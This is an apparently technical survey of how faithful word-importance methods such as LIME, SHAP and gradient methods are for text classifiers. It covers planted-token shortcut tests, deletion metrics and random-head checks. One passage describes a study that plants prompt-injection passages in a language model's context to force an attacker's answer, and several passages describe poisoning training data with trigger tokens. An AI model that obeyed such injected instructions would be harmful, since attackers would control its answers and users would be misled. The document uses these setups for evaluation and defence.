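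Kang and colleagues measured how well each surrogate predicted the model's output for 10,000 randomly masked versions of a text. They used DistilBERT for film reviews and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for two question-answering datasets. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more accurate than methods that give each word one score. On short inputs, it matched the best methods that test every group, but those methods become too slow as texts grow.

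The accuracy figures are for texts in which a random mask hides about half of the words. In a 400-word review, the mask almost never hides fewer than 150. A surrogate that predicts the classifier's outputs on these texts well does not necessarily predict the effect of deleting one slang word.

In a case study, GPT-4o mini answered a changed version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The correct answer was not to pull the lever, but the model answered incorrectly 92% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative effect for "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley" as a group. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was reacting to the familiar wording of the original puzzle. This is plausible, and rewording the question could test it.

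In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) present a method that needs about a tenth as many calls as SPEX, which uses around 20,000 for 100 parts. They noticed that when a large group of words matters, its smaller subgroups usually matter too. In 20 film reviews and 20 image captions, they took the groups with the largest coefficients and removed one word at a time. More than 80% of the resulting groups were also among those with the largest coefficients.

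Decision trees suit this pattern because a tree splits on one word and then on another within each branch. ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked texts, trains a collection of small trees to predict the outputs, and calculates the group coefficients from the trees without running the model again. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep the accuracy of the full collection of trees.

Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX with the lasso, fitted to single words, on three text datasets and one dataset of captioned images. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more accurate on average, and it kept improving with more calls to the model after the lasso had stopped. Removing the words ProxySPEX selected also changed the output over 20% more than removing those the lasso selected. The largest number of calls they tested for a review of 256 words was about 16,000, more than three times LIME's default.

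Trees can miss groups whose individual words have no effect on average, as in the simplified "never fails" example, where neither word looks useful for the first split. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that their method does worse when the groups are not nested. Both papers acknowledge that people find interactions harder to read than single scores. A list of 200 group coefficients may predict a classifier's output accurately without giving a moderator a clear explanation.

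### What a score implies about the model

Another theoretical objection applies to additive scores for any model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that for methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients, two common inferences are unsafe: that a positive score means increasing the feature raises the output, and that a zero score means the feature has no effect. A method is complete if it satisfies the efficiency axiom, with the average output over a baseline in place of the output for the empty text. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

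Together, the two properties fix a feature's score in such a model as the value of the feature's function at the input minus the function's average over the baseline. The score does not depend on the slope near the input, so a rising function and a falling one can have the same score. One can obtain any score by changing the function only away from the input.

The theorem expresses this as a limit on any test that uses only the score:

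specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Suppose a rule has at least a 0.9 probability of flagging each model that is sensitive to a feature. Then it also has a probability of about 0.9 or more of flagging some insensitive model, so in the worst case the rule is no better than guessing.

The proof assumes that features vary continuously, that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood of interest, and that the class of models includes suitable piecewise linear functions. Neural networks generally meet the last condition. Integrated gradients on word embeddings use continuous inputs, but in most LIME and SHAP explanations of text a word is either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues extend their argument to discrete features only informally, and only if the features have more than a few distinct values.

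A similar problem nevertheless arises with two words, A and B. The Shapley value of A is

½[F(A) − F(empty)] + ½[F(A, B) − F(B)]

The second bracket is the effect of deleting A from the full text, and the first can be any number. If the Shapley value is 1, deleting A could lower the log odds by 5 (if the first bracket is −3) or raise them by 3 (if the first bracket is 5). A trained classifier may rarely behave this erratically, but the score alone is not enough to rule this out.

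Complete and linear attribution methods exist, and the theorem limits what a user can conclude from their scores. It does not cover LIME, whose scores need not add up to the difference between two outputs. Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, is therefore too broad.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the result matters in practice on eight table and image datasets, but not on text. They asked whether a feature's score predicts the effect of small changes to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images no method was clearly better than chance. The tests made small adjustments to numbers, such as the brightness of a pixel, so they are weak evidence about deleting whole words.

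Reliable conclusions are still possible in special cases, since scores are accurate for linear models and a gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change. For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model repeatedly. For example, a moderator who wants to know whether deleting any one or two words would change a message's label can test those deletions.

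## Tests with a planted answer

Nobody knows in advance which words a trained classifier relies on, so it is hard to check whether importance scores are right. Researchers can plant a known answer by adding a token to the training data that determines the label. They then confirm that the trained model follows the token and check whether an importance method ranks it first. This test gives the most direct evidence about faithfulness because it doesn't depend on human opinions about which words should matter.

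In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues tested four kinds of importance method with planted answers. In one film-review sentence, one method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score and two gave it the lowest.

### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues used three types of shortcut:

- **Single token:** the token "#0" means that the label is 0, and "#1" means that it is 1.
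- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" decide the label only if a third special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both "#0" and "#1" are in the text, and whichever comes first decides the label.

The researchers planted each type of shortcut in three datasets: SST-2, whose sentences average 20 tokens; IMDb film reviews, which are about ten times longer; and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, of which 9% are toxic. To make a synthetic example, they took a real text, inserted the shortcut's tokens at random positions and set the label according to the rule, regardless of the text's content. The tokens were new to the model's vocabulary, so they had no earlier meaning. The synthetic examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, the researchers also inserted one of the tokens alone into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so the model had to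 learn the combination.

A planted token is the right answer only if the model uses it, and two checks confirmed that the models did. The BERT models trained with a shortcut reached at least 99.7% accuracy on entirely synthetic test sets. The models trained on the original data reached 50% on the same test sets, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label. On ordinary texts, the shortcut models lost 0.2 to 0.6 points of accuracy on average.

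The main measure is precision, the share of the planted tokens that a method places at the top of its ranking. For a two-token shortcut, a method that ranks one planted token first and the other tenth scores 0.5.

### Results on BERT

The table gives the precision of six methods. The three LIME columns use 3,000 samples and differ in what replaces a removed token. The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector at a token's embedding, and integrated gradients use the mask token as the baseline.

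| Dataset and shortcut | LIME, unknown-word token | LIME, mask token | LIME, deletion | Gradient norm | Integrated gradients | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| SST-2, context | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| SST-2, ordered | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| IMDb, single | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.59 |
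| IMDb, context | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| IMDb, ordered | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Toxicity, single | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Toxicity, context | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Toxicity, ordered | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

With the unknown-word token, LIME found single tokens almost every time (0.98 to 1.00). A model-agnostic method can therefore recover what a Transformer uses, at least when one token decides the label. LIME did worse on tokens that matter only in context (0.59 to 0.88) and on ordered pairs (0.71 to 0.78). The gradient norm, a white-box method, scored 0.87 to 1.00 in every test. It is a better first choice than LIME for anyone who has the weights of a BERT classifier and suspects a simple shortcut.

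LIME's results also depended on the number of samples, with most of the improvement coming from the first 1,000. It found the single token in 67% of the Wikipedia comments with 100 samples, 98% with 1,000 and 100% with 3,000. For ordered pairs in IMDb reviews, its precision was 0.44, 0.70 and 0.71 at the same sample sizes.

The unknown-word token usually worked better than the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because fine-tuning changes the model's response to the unknown-word token, while the mask token doesn't occur in fine-tuning. Deletion did worst on average, but it was slightly better than either token on the long IMDb reviews, probably because one missing word disturbs a long text less than a short one.

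The ranks of the planted tokens suggest another reason for some of LIME's misses. In the IMDb reviews with a context rule, LIME's precision was 0.77. If it always found at least one of the two planted tokens, it missed the other in 46% of the reviews. Finding both tokens meant reading down to rank 97 on average. On that assumption, the missed token's average rank was about 209, near the bottom of the ranking, since the reviews had roughly 200 to 250 tokens.

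A token near the bottom of the ranking has a strongly negative score, so LIME probably detected its influence but counted it as evidence against the label. A token whose influence LIME missed would score near zero and usually rank near the middle. The negative score could arise if the context token by itself pushes the model towards one class, since it would then seem to support the label in half of the texts and count against it in the other half.

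This kind of error cannot occur with the gradient norm, because it has no sign. Part of its lead may therefore come from how the test ranks signed scores, and sorting LIME's scores by absolute value would show how much. The missing sign is also a drawback, as it is for attention weights.

The gradient norm was less successful on the study's other architecture, an LSTM, where it scored 0.50 to 0.56 on the two-token shortcuts, while LIME scored 0.66 to 0.85. Gradient × input, the weakest method in the table, found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM. Small choices within a method can matter just as much. Some earlier studies averaged the entries of the gradient vector instead of taking its length, which lowers precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46.

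A user therefore can't assume that the best method for one model is the best for another. LIME's results were more stable across the two architectures, which is a point in favour of model-agnostic methods. All these figures come from one trained model per condition, and the study did not include Shapley values.

### Several triggers at once

In the tests above, the planted tokens are all necessary for the rule. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tests the opposite case, where any one of several code words is enough to make a model choose the decision "immediate". When the text contained only one code word, removing it lowered the probability of "immediate" from about 0.98 to below 0.01, and all four methods tested, including leave-one-out and LIME, always ranked that word first.

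With redundant code words, precision fell:

| Code words, any of which is enough | Leave-one-out | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Leave-one-out fails here for the same reason as with "superb brilliant". LIME removes many words at once, but removing the three redundant words changes the classifier's output only when all three are missing. Under LIME's default settings, samples missing all three have about 7% of the total weight, compared with about 30% for samples missing a given word.

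The paper's own variant of SHAP concentrated more of its positive scores on the three code words than the other methods did, as would be expected from the Shapley values for "superb brilliant". Each group had only 20 to 28 cases.

### Mosaics of labelled sentences

In *TextFocus*, Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024) avoid artificial planted tokens by planting whole sentences. They take sentences that the classifier labels correctly when each is classified alone, and join them into a "mosaic", half from the class to be explained and half from other classes. In a mosaic of "The cast is superb" and "The plot is dull", evidence for "positive" should be in the first sentence and evidence against it in the second.

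The TextFocus score is the share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, that falls in the right place. Suppose that a method gives the first sentence an average of +0.30 in positive scores and −0.05 in negative ones, and the second sentence +0.05 and −0.20. The correct part is 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50 out of 0.60, so the score is 0.83. Chance is 0.5. (The formula as printed adds the negative scores without removing their signs, which would make the terms cancel out, so this is presumably a slip.)

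Mariotti and colleagues tested six methods on DistilBERT classifiers for SST-2, IMDb and a set of tweets labelled with six emotions. Only two methods were clearly better than chance:

| Method | SST-2 | IMDb | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| LIME | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Four other gradient-based methods | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

LIME did well in both studies, whereas integrated gradients came first here but were often mediocre in the shortcut tests. The difference may be because Mariotti and colleagues used the unknown-word token as the baseline, which they found worked best. The four weak methods include a plain gradient, but its entries were averaged, and that version also failed on BERT. The comparison did not include the gradient norm, which has no sign and so could not have done well.

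A mosaic is a less exact test than a planted token because the right answer is a whole sentence rather than a single word. A method that gave all its positive scores to "the" in the first sentence would get full marks for that sentence. Real reviews also mix praise and criticism, so a negative review may contain some evidence for "positive". On the other hand, the evidence in a mosaic is ordinary language that the classifier learned from ordinary training data.

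### Larger decoder models

BERT is small by current standards, and tests on larger decoders mostly plant something other than a token. *TracLLM* (2025) inserts passages into the long texts that a language model reads before answering a question. In one test, these passages are prompt injections, instructions that make the model produce an attacker's chosen answer. The importance method then has to identify the passages responsible for that answer.

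On the question-answering dataset MuSiQue, LIME and a similar method reached a precision of 0.72, Shapley values reached 0.68, and the paper's own method reached 0.94. LIME and Shapley values were thus still useful on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is about 70 times the size of BERT-base, but more than a quarter of the passages they flagged were harmless. The default setting inserts five malicious passages. If any one of them is enough to change the answer, they are as redundant as the code words above.

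A researcher can plant a shortcut in a closed model by writing it into the instructions, even though planting one by training isn't possible. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, did this with three GPT models and two Llama models, the larger with 70 billion parameters. Each model explained thousands of topics related to climate, health and gender equality. When a topic met a hidden condition, a program added an instruction that changed the style of the answer. Under one rule, uncommon topics with a fairly positive image received long explanations.

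SHAP was then tested on identifying which of 11 properties of a topic, such as how common or controversial it was, had triggered the change. On a scale where 1 means the relevant properties always came first, it scored 0.42 on each GPT model and 0.33 on each Llama model.

These scores are low, but they are weak evidence about SHAP as a method for scoring words. When SHAP needed the output for an altered topic, Sovrano's version looked up the most similar topic it already had instead of querying the model again with a changed prompt. The explanation is also for the whole dataset, and its features are the language model's own ratings of the topics.

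None of these studies repeats the full protocol of Bastings and colleagues on a large decoder, with a token planted in the training data and a precision score for each method. Doing so would be expensive but not difficult for anyone who can fine-tune an open model.

### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

In a planted-token test, the researcher knows what to look for, and every test text contains it. A user inspecting an unfamiliar model has neither advantage. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation in image classifiers for hand x-rays, knee x-rays and dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the planted signal if adding it to other images switched more than 85%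 of their predictions to that class.

Gradient-based heat maps highlighted the tag when the user knew about it and looked at images that contained it. They were much less reliable for the blur, even when the user knew about it. For images without the tag, the heat maps of a faulty model gave no clear sign that anything was wrong. This is partly unavoidable, because no method can highlight something that isn't in the input.

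The heat maps also gave false positives. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely a heat map matched one that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The table gives the results for integrated gradients.

| Task | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand x-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee x-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.79 | 0.77 |

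For dog breeds, the heat maps look almost the same for both kinds of model. A tag is visually striking, and the heat maps highlight it whether or not the model uses it. A precision test on shortcut models can't detect this problem, because it never applies the method to a model that ignores the planted token. In text, a rare or odd-looking word could produce the same false alarm.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With no explanation, the median rating for the faulty model was 4. With gradient heat maps it was 3, even among people warned about possible shortcuts. Only a method that tests for a concept named in advance led people to reject the model, and only if they had received the warning.

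The study did not test LIME, SHAP or any text classifier, and its pessimistic conclusion is disputed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal a shortcut the user doesn't know about, and argues that some explanations may do so.

For text, one remedy is to score many examples and look for words that rank high more often than their meaning would justify. This can take a large sample. If a shortcut occurs in 0.3% of reviews, a random sample of 100 reviews has only about a 26% chance of containing it.

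Testing for false alarms calls for a model with nothing to find, rather than one with a planted shortcut. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses models that should have learned no connection between the label and any word or position. If a method still consistently favours certain words or positions, that preference cannot reflect evidence the model learned for a class. Running both tests would show how often a method finds a real shortcut and how often it reports one that isn't there.

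### From artificial tokens to natural cues

Tokens such as "#0" are unusually easy to find because they have no other meaning and always decide the label, whatever else the text contains. Most words in a review are weaker evidence, and many support the same label. High precision on planted tokens therefore doesn't show that a method correctly ranks "dull", "slow" and "predictable" in a review that contains all three.

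Bastings and colleagues defend their design by pointing to similar cues in real data. BERT classifiers trained on IMDb reviews learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review. Much as in the two-token shortcuts, the "3" means nothing by itself and the order of the words matters. Bastings and colleagues also accept that word scores suit only shortcuts made of particular words. If a classifier relied on the overlap between two sentences or on a grammatical pattern, highlighting a dozen words would hardly reveal it.

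Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used a more natural cue, the names of actors. They edited IMDb reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small decoder, on them. Although the names were in only 0.3% of the training texts, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when the "negative" actor's name replaced the original one. The model still classified many of these reviews correctly, so the name strongly influenced the labels but did not decide all of them.

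They then took 1,000 positive reviews and compared the scores for the "negative" actor's name with those for a random name in the same place. LIME separated the two kinds of name better than integrated gradients. Eshuijs and colleagues also built a new white-box method from the attention heads responsible for the shortcut. LIME did about as well as this method on one of two measures, but the new method was better on the other, which accounts for how far apart the scores are. The new method needed only one run of the model per review, while LIME needed 3,000.

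This is the best evidence here that LIME's success extends beyond made-up tokens, although it concerns one kind of cue in one small model. The task was also easier than searching for an unknown shortcut, since the researchers knew that the shortcut was a name and compared only names. A developer who suspects a specific cue is in a similar position and can test methods the same way, by planting a similar cue in a copy of the training data, retraining the classifier, and seeing which method and settings find it.

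## Deletion scores and randomised models

Most texts contain no planted token, so there is no known right answer to compare importance scores with. Instead, researchers usually judge the scores by deleting the words that a method ranks highest and measuring how much the model's prediction changes. If the scores are faithful, deleting those words should change the prediction more than deleting others would.

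### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two measures became standard with *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. Both apply to a rationale, the set of words that an explanation presents as the reason for a prediction. If m(x) is the probability that the model gives its predicted class for text x, and r is the rationale, then

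comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the model loses confidence without it. It has low sufficiency, because the model reaches the same prediction from the rationale alone.

The toy classifier gives "The dull superb" a probability of 0.68 of being positive. The table shows both measures for rationales of one word.

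| Rationale | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| dull | 0.92 | −0.24 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| superb | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.95 | −0.27 |

"Superb" is the best rationale on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but the two measures can conflict. In "superb brilliant", either word alone is fully sufficient, but neither has any comprehensiveness, because removing one leaves the other to support the label.

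DeYoung and colleagues report these measures separately from agreement with the human markings, which they treat as evidence of plausibility. They say that how to measure faithfulness is an open question, and they don't claim that their measures are the best.

### Deletion curves

Someone has to decide how many words a rationale contains. Area-based scores avoid this choice by deleting words one after another, from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and calculating the area under the curve of the remaining probability. A small area means that the probability fell early. The toy classifier's Shapley values (−0.05 for "The", −1.82 for "dull" and +2.63 for "superb") produce different curves depending on how one sorts them:

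| Order of deletion | Full text | One word deleted | Two deleted | All deleted | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb, The, dull (highest score first) | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| superb, dull, The (largest score first, ignoring signs) | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| dull, The, superb (lowest score first) | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

"Dull" has a large effect on the classifier, but it counts against the label, so an order that deletes it early gets a worse area. Attention weights and the gradient norm have no sign, which is a disadvantage here, although it probably helped the gradient norm in the tests with planted tokens.

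### Nine methods on three architectures

In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) ran an area-based test on BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network. The tasks were natural language inference (e-SNLI) and sentiment classification of film reviews and tweets. They masked from 0% to 100% of the tokens in steps of 10%, starting with the highest-scoring tokens, and calculated the area under the resulting F1 curve, where lower is better. The BERT results are averages over five trained models.

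| Method | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 56.1 | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Gradient norm | 38.0 | 49.1 | 39.3 |
| Gradient × input, length of the vector | 37.1 | 50.2 | 37.0 |
| Gradient × input, average of the entries | 57.0 | 64.5 | 55.5 |
| LIME | 48.1 | 59.0 | 42.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 55.2 | 69.0 | 52.2 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 56.1 | 65.8 | 53.0 |

In all nine combinations of model and task, a gradient method that used the length of the vector scored best. For BERT on the film reviews, however, no method clearly beat random scores. The reviews average 835 tokens, more than the 512 that BERT can read, and the results varied widely between the five models.

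The model-agnostic methods did poorly, but this may not reflect the methods themselves. The figure for Shapley values on e-SNLI is identical to the random one, including the standard deviation of 0.71, so it may be a copying error. LIME also seems to have used only about ten altered texts per explanation on that task, compared with its default of 5,000. Leave-one-out needs roughly 28 runs for a text of average length, and by the paper's count of operations, LIME took about 38% as much computation.

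Atanasova and colleagues also measured other properties, such as how well the scores predict the model's confidence. LIME, Shapley values and leave-one-out did best on this measure, as expected of methods that record changes in confidence. The overall conclusion in favour of gradients is based on an average of all the properties, including agreement with human annotators, rather than on faithfulness alone.

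### Retrained models and random heads

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, combined a deletion test with two checks that involve a second model. They used BERT, RoBERTa and their smaller versions, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa. Each of the four encoders classified financial headlines, SST-2 sentences and IMDb reviews by sentiment, and biographies by profession, which makes 16 cases.

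The deletion test replaces tokens with the unknown-word token, in order of importance, until the label changes. The table gives the average percentage of tokens that had to be replaced for BERT.

| Ranking | Headlines | SST-2 | IMDb | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 72 | 61 | 58 | 51 |
| Gradient norm | 68 | 50 | 46 | 28 |
| SmoothGrad | 68 | 46 | 45 | 27 |
| Integrated gradients | 68 | 38 | 39 | 24 |
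| KernelSHAP | 60 | 22 | 10 | 15 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several copies of the input with added noise. KernelSHAP, which used about 2,000 subsets per text, did best in all 16 cases. On IMDb with BERT, the label changed after 10% of the tokens were removed in KernelSHAP's order, compared with 58% in a random order. The headlines were difficult for every method, perhaps because many headlines are neutral and stay neutral when words are missing.

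For the first check, Zafar and colleagues trained each classifier twice. Both versions started from the same pre-trained encoder, but with different random values in the head, the small network on top that produces the label. The two versions gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of the test texts. For texts where the labels agreed, they compared the two versions' top 25% of tokens by dividing the number of tokens in both lists by the number in at least one. Two random lists would overlap by about 14% on this measure.

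For the second check, they replaced the trained head with a random one and left the encoder unchanged. They call this model "untrained", although its encoder still contains everything learned in pre-training. The averages over the 16 cases are:

| Method | Overlap between two trainings | Overlap between trained and random head |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
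| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

Importance scores should depend on what the classifier has learned. KernelSHAP passes this check because its overlap falls from 65% to 29% when the head is random. The 29% includes an outlier of 85% for RoBERTa on IMDb, where the random head apparently gave every text the same label. The gradient norm fails the check because its top tokens are about as similar for a random head as for a second training.

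The way the models were built helps explain the gradient norm's failure. Training changed at most the last two layers of the encoder, so the models shared nearly all their weights. The gradient norm probably depends mainly on how sensitive this shared encoder is to a token. The norm also has no sign, so a token with a large effect ranks high whichever class it supports, which may raise the overlap. Ranking KernelSHAP's scores by absolute value would show how much of its lead comes from their sign.

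KernelSHAP falls short on the other check. Its overlap of 65% means that about a fifth of the tokens in each list are missing from the other. In one positive SST-2 sentence, the gradient norm's two lists of six tokens shared only "at" and "yarn".

For KernelSHAP, both could be correct. Exact Shapley values depend only on the model's outputs, so two models with the same output for every altered text must have the same values. Any difference therefore comes from sampling error or from the models disagreeing on fragments even though they agree on complete texts. Running KernelSHAP twice on one model would show how much is sampling error, but Zafar and colleagues don't report this comparison.

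They also ran the deletion test on the models with random heads, and KernelSHAP still beat a random order. On IMDb with BERT, the label changed after 9% of the tokens were deleted in KernelSHAP's order, compared with 42% in a random order. They count this as a failure for all the methods, because a model that has not learned the task should have no important words.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because a random head still computes a definite function of the text. Suppose the toy classifier keeps its weights of 1, 3 and 4 but has values of +3 for "The", 0 for "dull" and −2 for "superb". The log odds are (3 + 0 − 8)/8 = −0.63, so the label is negative. Deleting "superb" raises the log odds to 3/4 = 0.75 and makes the label positive. A method that ranks "superb" first is therefore right about this classifier, even though the classifier's values make no sense. A faithful method should beat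 a random order on any model whose label depends on the text. The result does show that a good deletion score isn't evidence that the model has learned anything sensible.

### Judging removal by removal

KernelSHAP had an advantage in this test because Zafar and colleagues replaced tokens with the unknown-word token both to calculate its scores and to judge them. Atanasova and colleagues calculated leave-one-out scores by replacing tokens with zeros, but used a mask token in the test. This difference may partly explain why methods based on removal did so well in one study and so badly in the other.

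Testing deletion-based importance scores by deleting words is circular, but this is harmless if the user wants to know how deleting words affects the output. A moderator who wants to know which deletions change a label, for example, should prefer scores that predict those changes. The circularity becomes a problem when someone treats a deletion test as independent proof that the classifier used certain words to classify the complete text, because the method and the test can share errors on out-of-distribution inputs.

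Retraining tests are meant to avoid unfamiliar inputs. The researcher removes the top-scoring words from every training and test text, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how much accuracy is lost. Because the new model was trained on shortened texts, a loss of accuracy means that useful information is gone.

But the new model may use different words from the original. If most positive reviews contain both "superb" and "brilliant", a model trained without "superb" can rely on "brilliant" and lose no accuracy, even if the original model relied entirely on "superb". Recursive masking deals with this redundancy by calculating new scores for the retrained model after each round, masking the words it relies on, and training again. Once "brilliant" is also masked, accuracy should fall.

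The masks can also reveal the label. If a method hides the praise in positive reviews and the criticism in negative ones, the new model may learn to classify reviews by where the gaps are. Retraining also takes a lot of computation, since comparing six methods at ten levels of masking with five random starting points requires training 300 models. Above all, retraining measures which words contain information about the label in the dataset, not why one deployed model labelled one review as negative.

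Training a single model to handle masked texts takes much less computation. F-Fidelity (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the model on altered inputs before testing explanations. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) object that this tests whether explanations would be faithful to a model that understood altered inputs, not to the model in use.

### Disagreement between methods and tests

Krishna and colleagues call the conflict between importance methods the "disagreement problem". Atanasova and colleagues illustrate it with one tweet, in which the methods they tested highlight different words.

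Two importance methods can disagree without either being wrong. The words in "superb brilliant" get different leave-one-out scores and Shapley values because the two methods measure different things, and both results are correct. Neely and colleagues argued in *Order in the Court* that agreement between methods does not show that they are right.

Deletion tests also conflict on which method is best. Shapley values scored close to random in tests by Atanasova and colleagues but best in tests by Zafar and colleagues. Integrated gradients matched SHAP on medical texts but came last in the tests published with SLALOM. These studies differ in their models, text lengths, sample sizes and removal rules, so a ranking of methods from one study is weak evidence of how they would rank on another classifier.

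### Comparison with random tokens

A raw deletion score is hard to interpret on its own, since removing almost any words can damage a prediction. Basu and Chakraborty therefore compare each explanation with random sets of tokens of the same size. Their test keeps the top 20% of tokens and changes the rest:

1. It calculates how much of the prediction survives, as (s(kept) − s(empty)) / (s(full) − s(empty)), where s is the model's score for the label.
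2. It does the same for 50 random sets of tokens.
3. It reports the win rate, the share of random sets that the explanation beats.

In the paper's example, the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" has a score of 0.78, and an empty text has 0.50. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so these two words retain 0.22/0.28 = 79% of the prediction. If this beats 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%. This is still weak evidence for a single text, because the paper's formula gives a p-value of at least 5/51, or about 0.10.

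Basu and Chakraborty tested attention weights and gradients on seven language models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and four English datasets, for a total of 56 settings. When they deleted every token except those the method selected, its win rate against random sets of tokens was below 50% in 18 settings, 14 of them with gradients. They call these explanations "anti-faithful". For some short reviews, the gradient method selected the word "a" and none of the adjectives, and it did worse than every random set.

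The label is too strong for many of the 18 settings. Half of them had win rates between 45% and 50%, and the test counts a tie as a loss, which lowers the rate slightly on short texts. GPT-2 was also near chance on some tasks. With the standard prompts, its accuracy was 52% on SST-2, which has two classes, and 31% on e-SNLI, which has three.

The result also depends on what happens to the other tokens. Instead of deleting them, Basu and Chakraborty replaced them with tokens from other texts in the dataset. Replacement lowered the win rate of attention weights in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 86% to 43% on e-SNLI but raised it from 71% to 92% on IMDb. In 5 of 28 comparisons, switching to replacement moved attention's win rate across the 55% threshold that the paper uses for positive evidence. They recommend testing with at least two kinds of removal and treating a large gap between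 the results as uncertainty about the explanation.

The tests on language models did not include LIME or SHAP, so the 18 settings provide no evidence about model-agnostic methods. A smaller test on BERT did include LIME. On SST-2, LIME preserved the most of the prediction (0.62, compared with 0.39 for gradients), but it was significantly better than random tokens for only 11% of the texts. The other methods were not significantly better than random for any text. On IMDb, gradients were significantly better than random for 57% of the texts, and LIME for none. This may be partly because LIME has many more coefficients to estimate in a long review.

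Basu and Chakraborty also show that a raw score can be misleading. They applied both approaches to models' written reasoning in 120 settings, removing whole steps instead of words. The conclusions differed in 53 settings, and in 49 of those the raw comprehensiveness score was favourable while the comparison with random steps was not. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on SST-2, comprehensiveness was 0.86, but the chosen steps beat only 20% of the random selections.

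### Controlling how much text remains

Random baselines are only fair if every method removes the same amount of text. Some recent tests use the scores as probabilities: a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying in the text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method with higher scores then keeps more words. On IMDb reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while four gradient-based methods kept 18 to 21. The random scores also got a better sufficiency result, 0.132 compared with at most 0.089. (In this version of the test, higher is better.)

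To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π:

(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here m is the number of tokens. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.16 and 0.01, which lowers their average from 0.47 to 0.33 without changing their order. The test repeats this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculates the area under the resulting curve.

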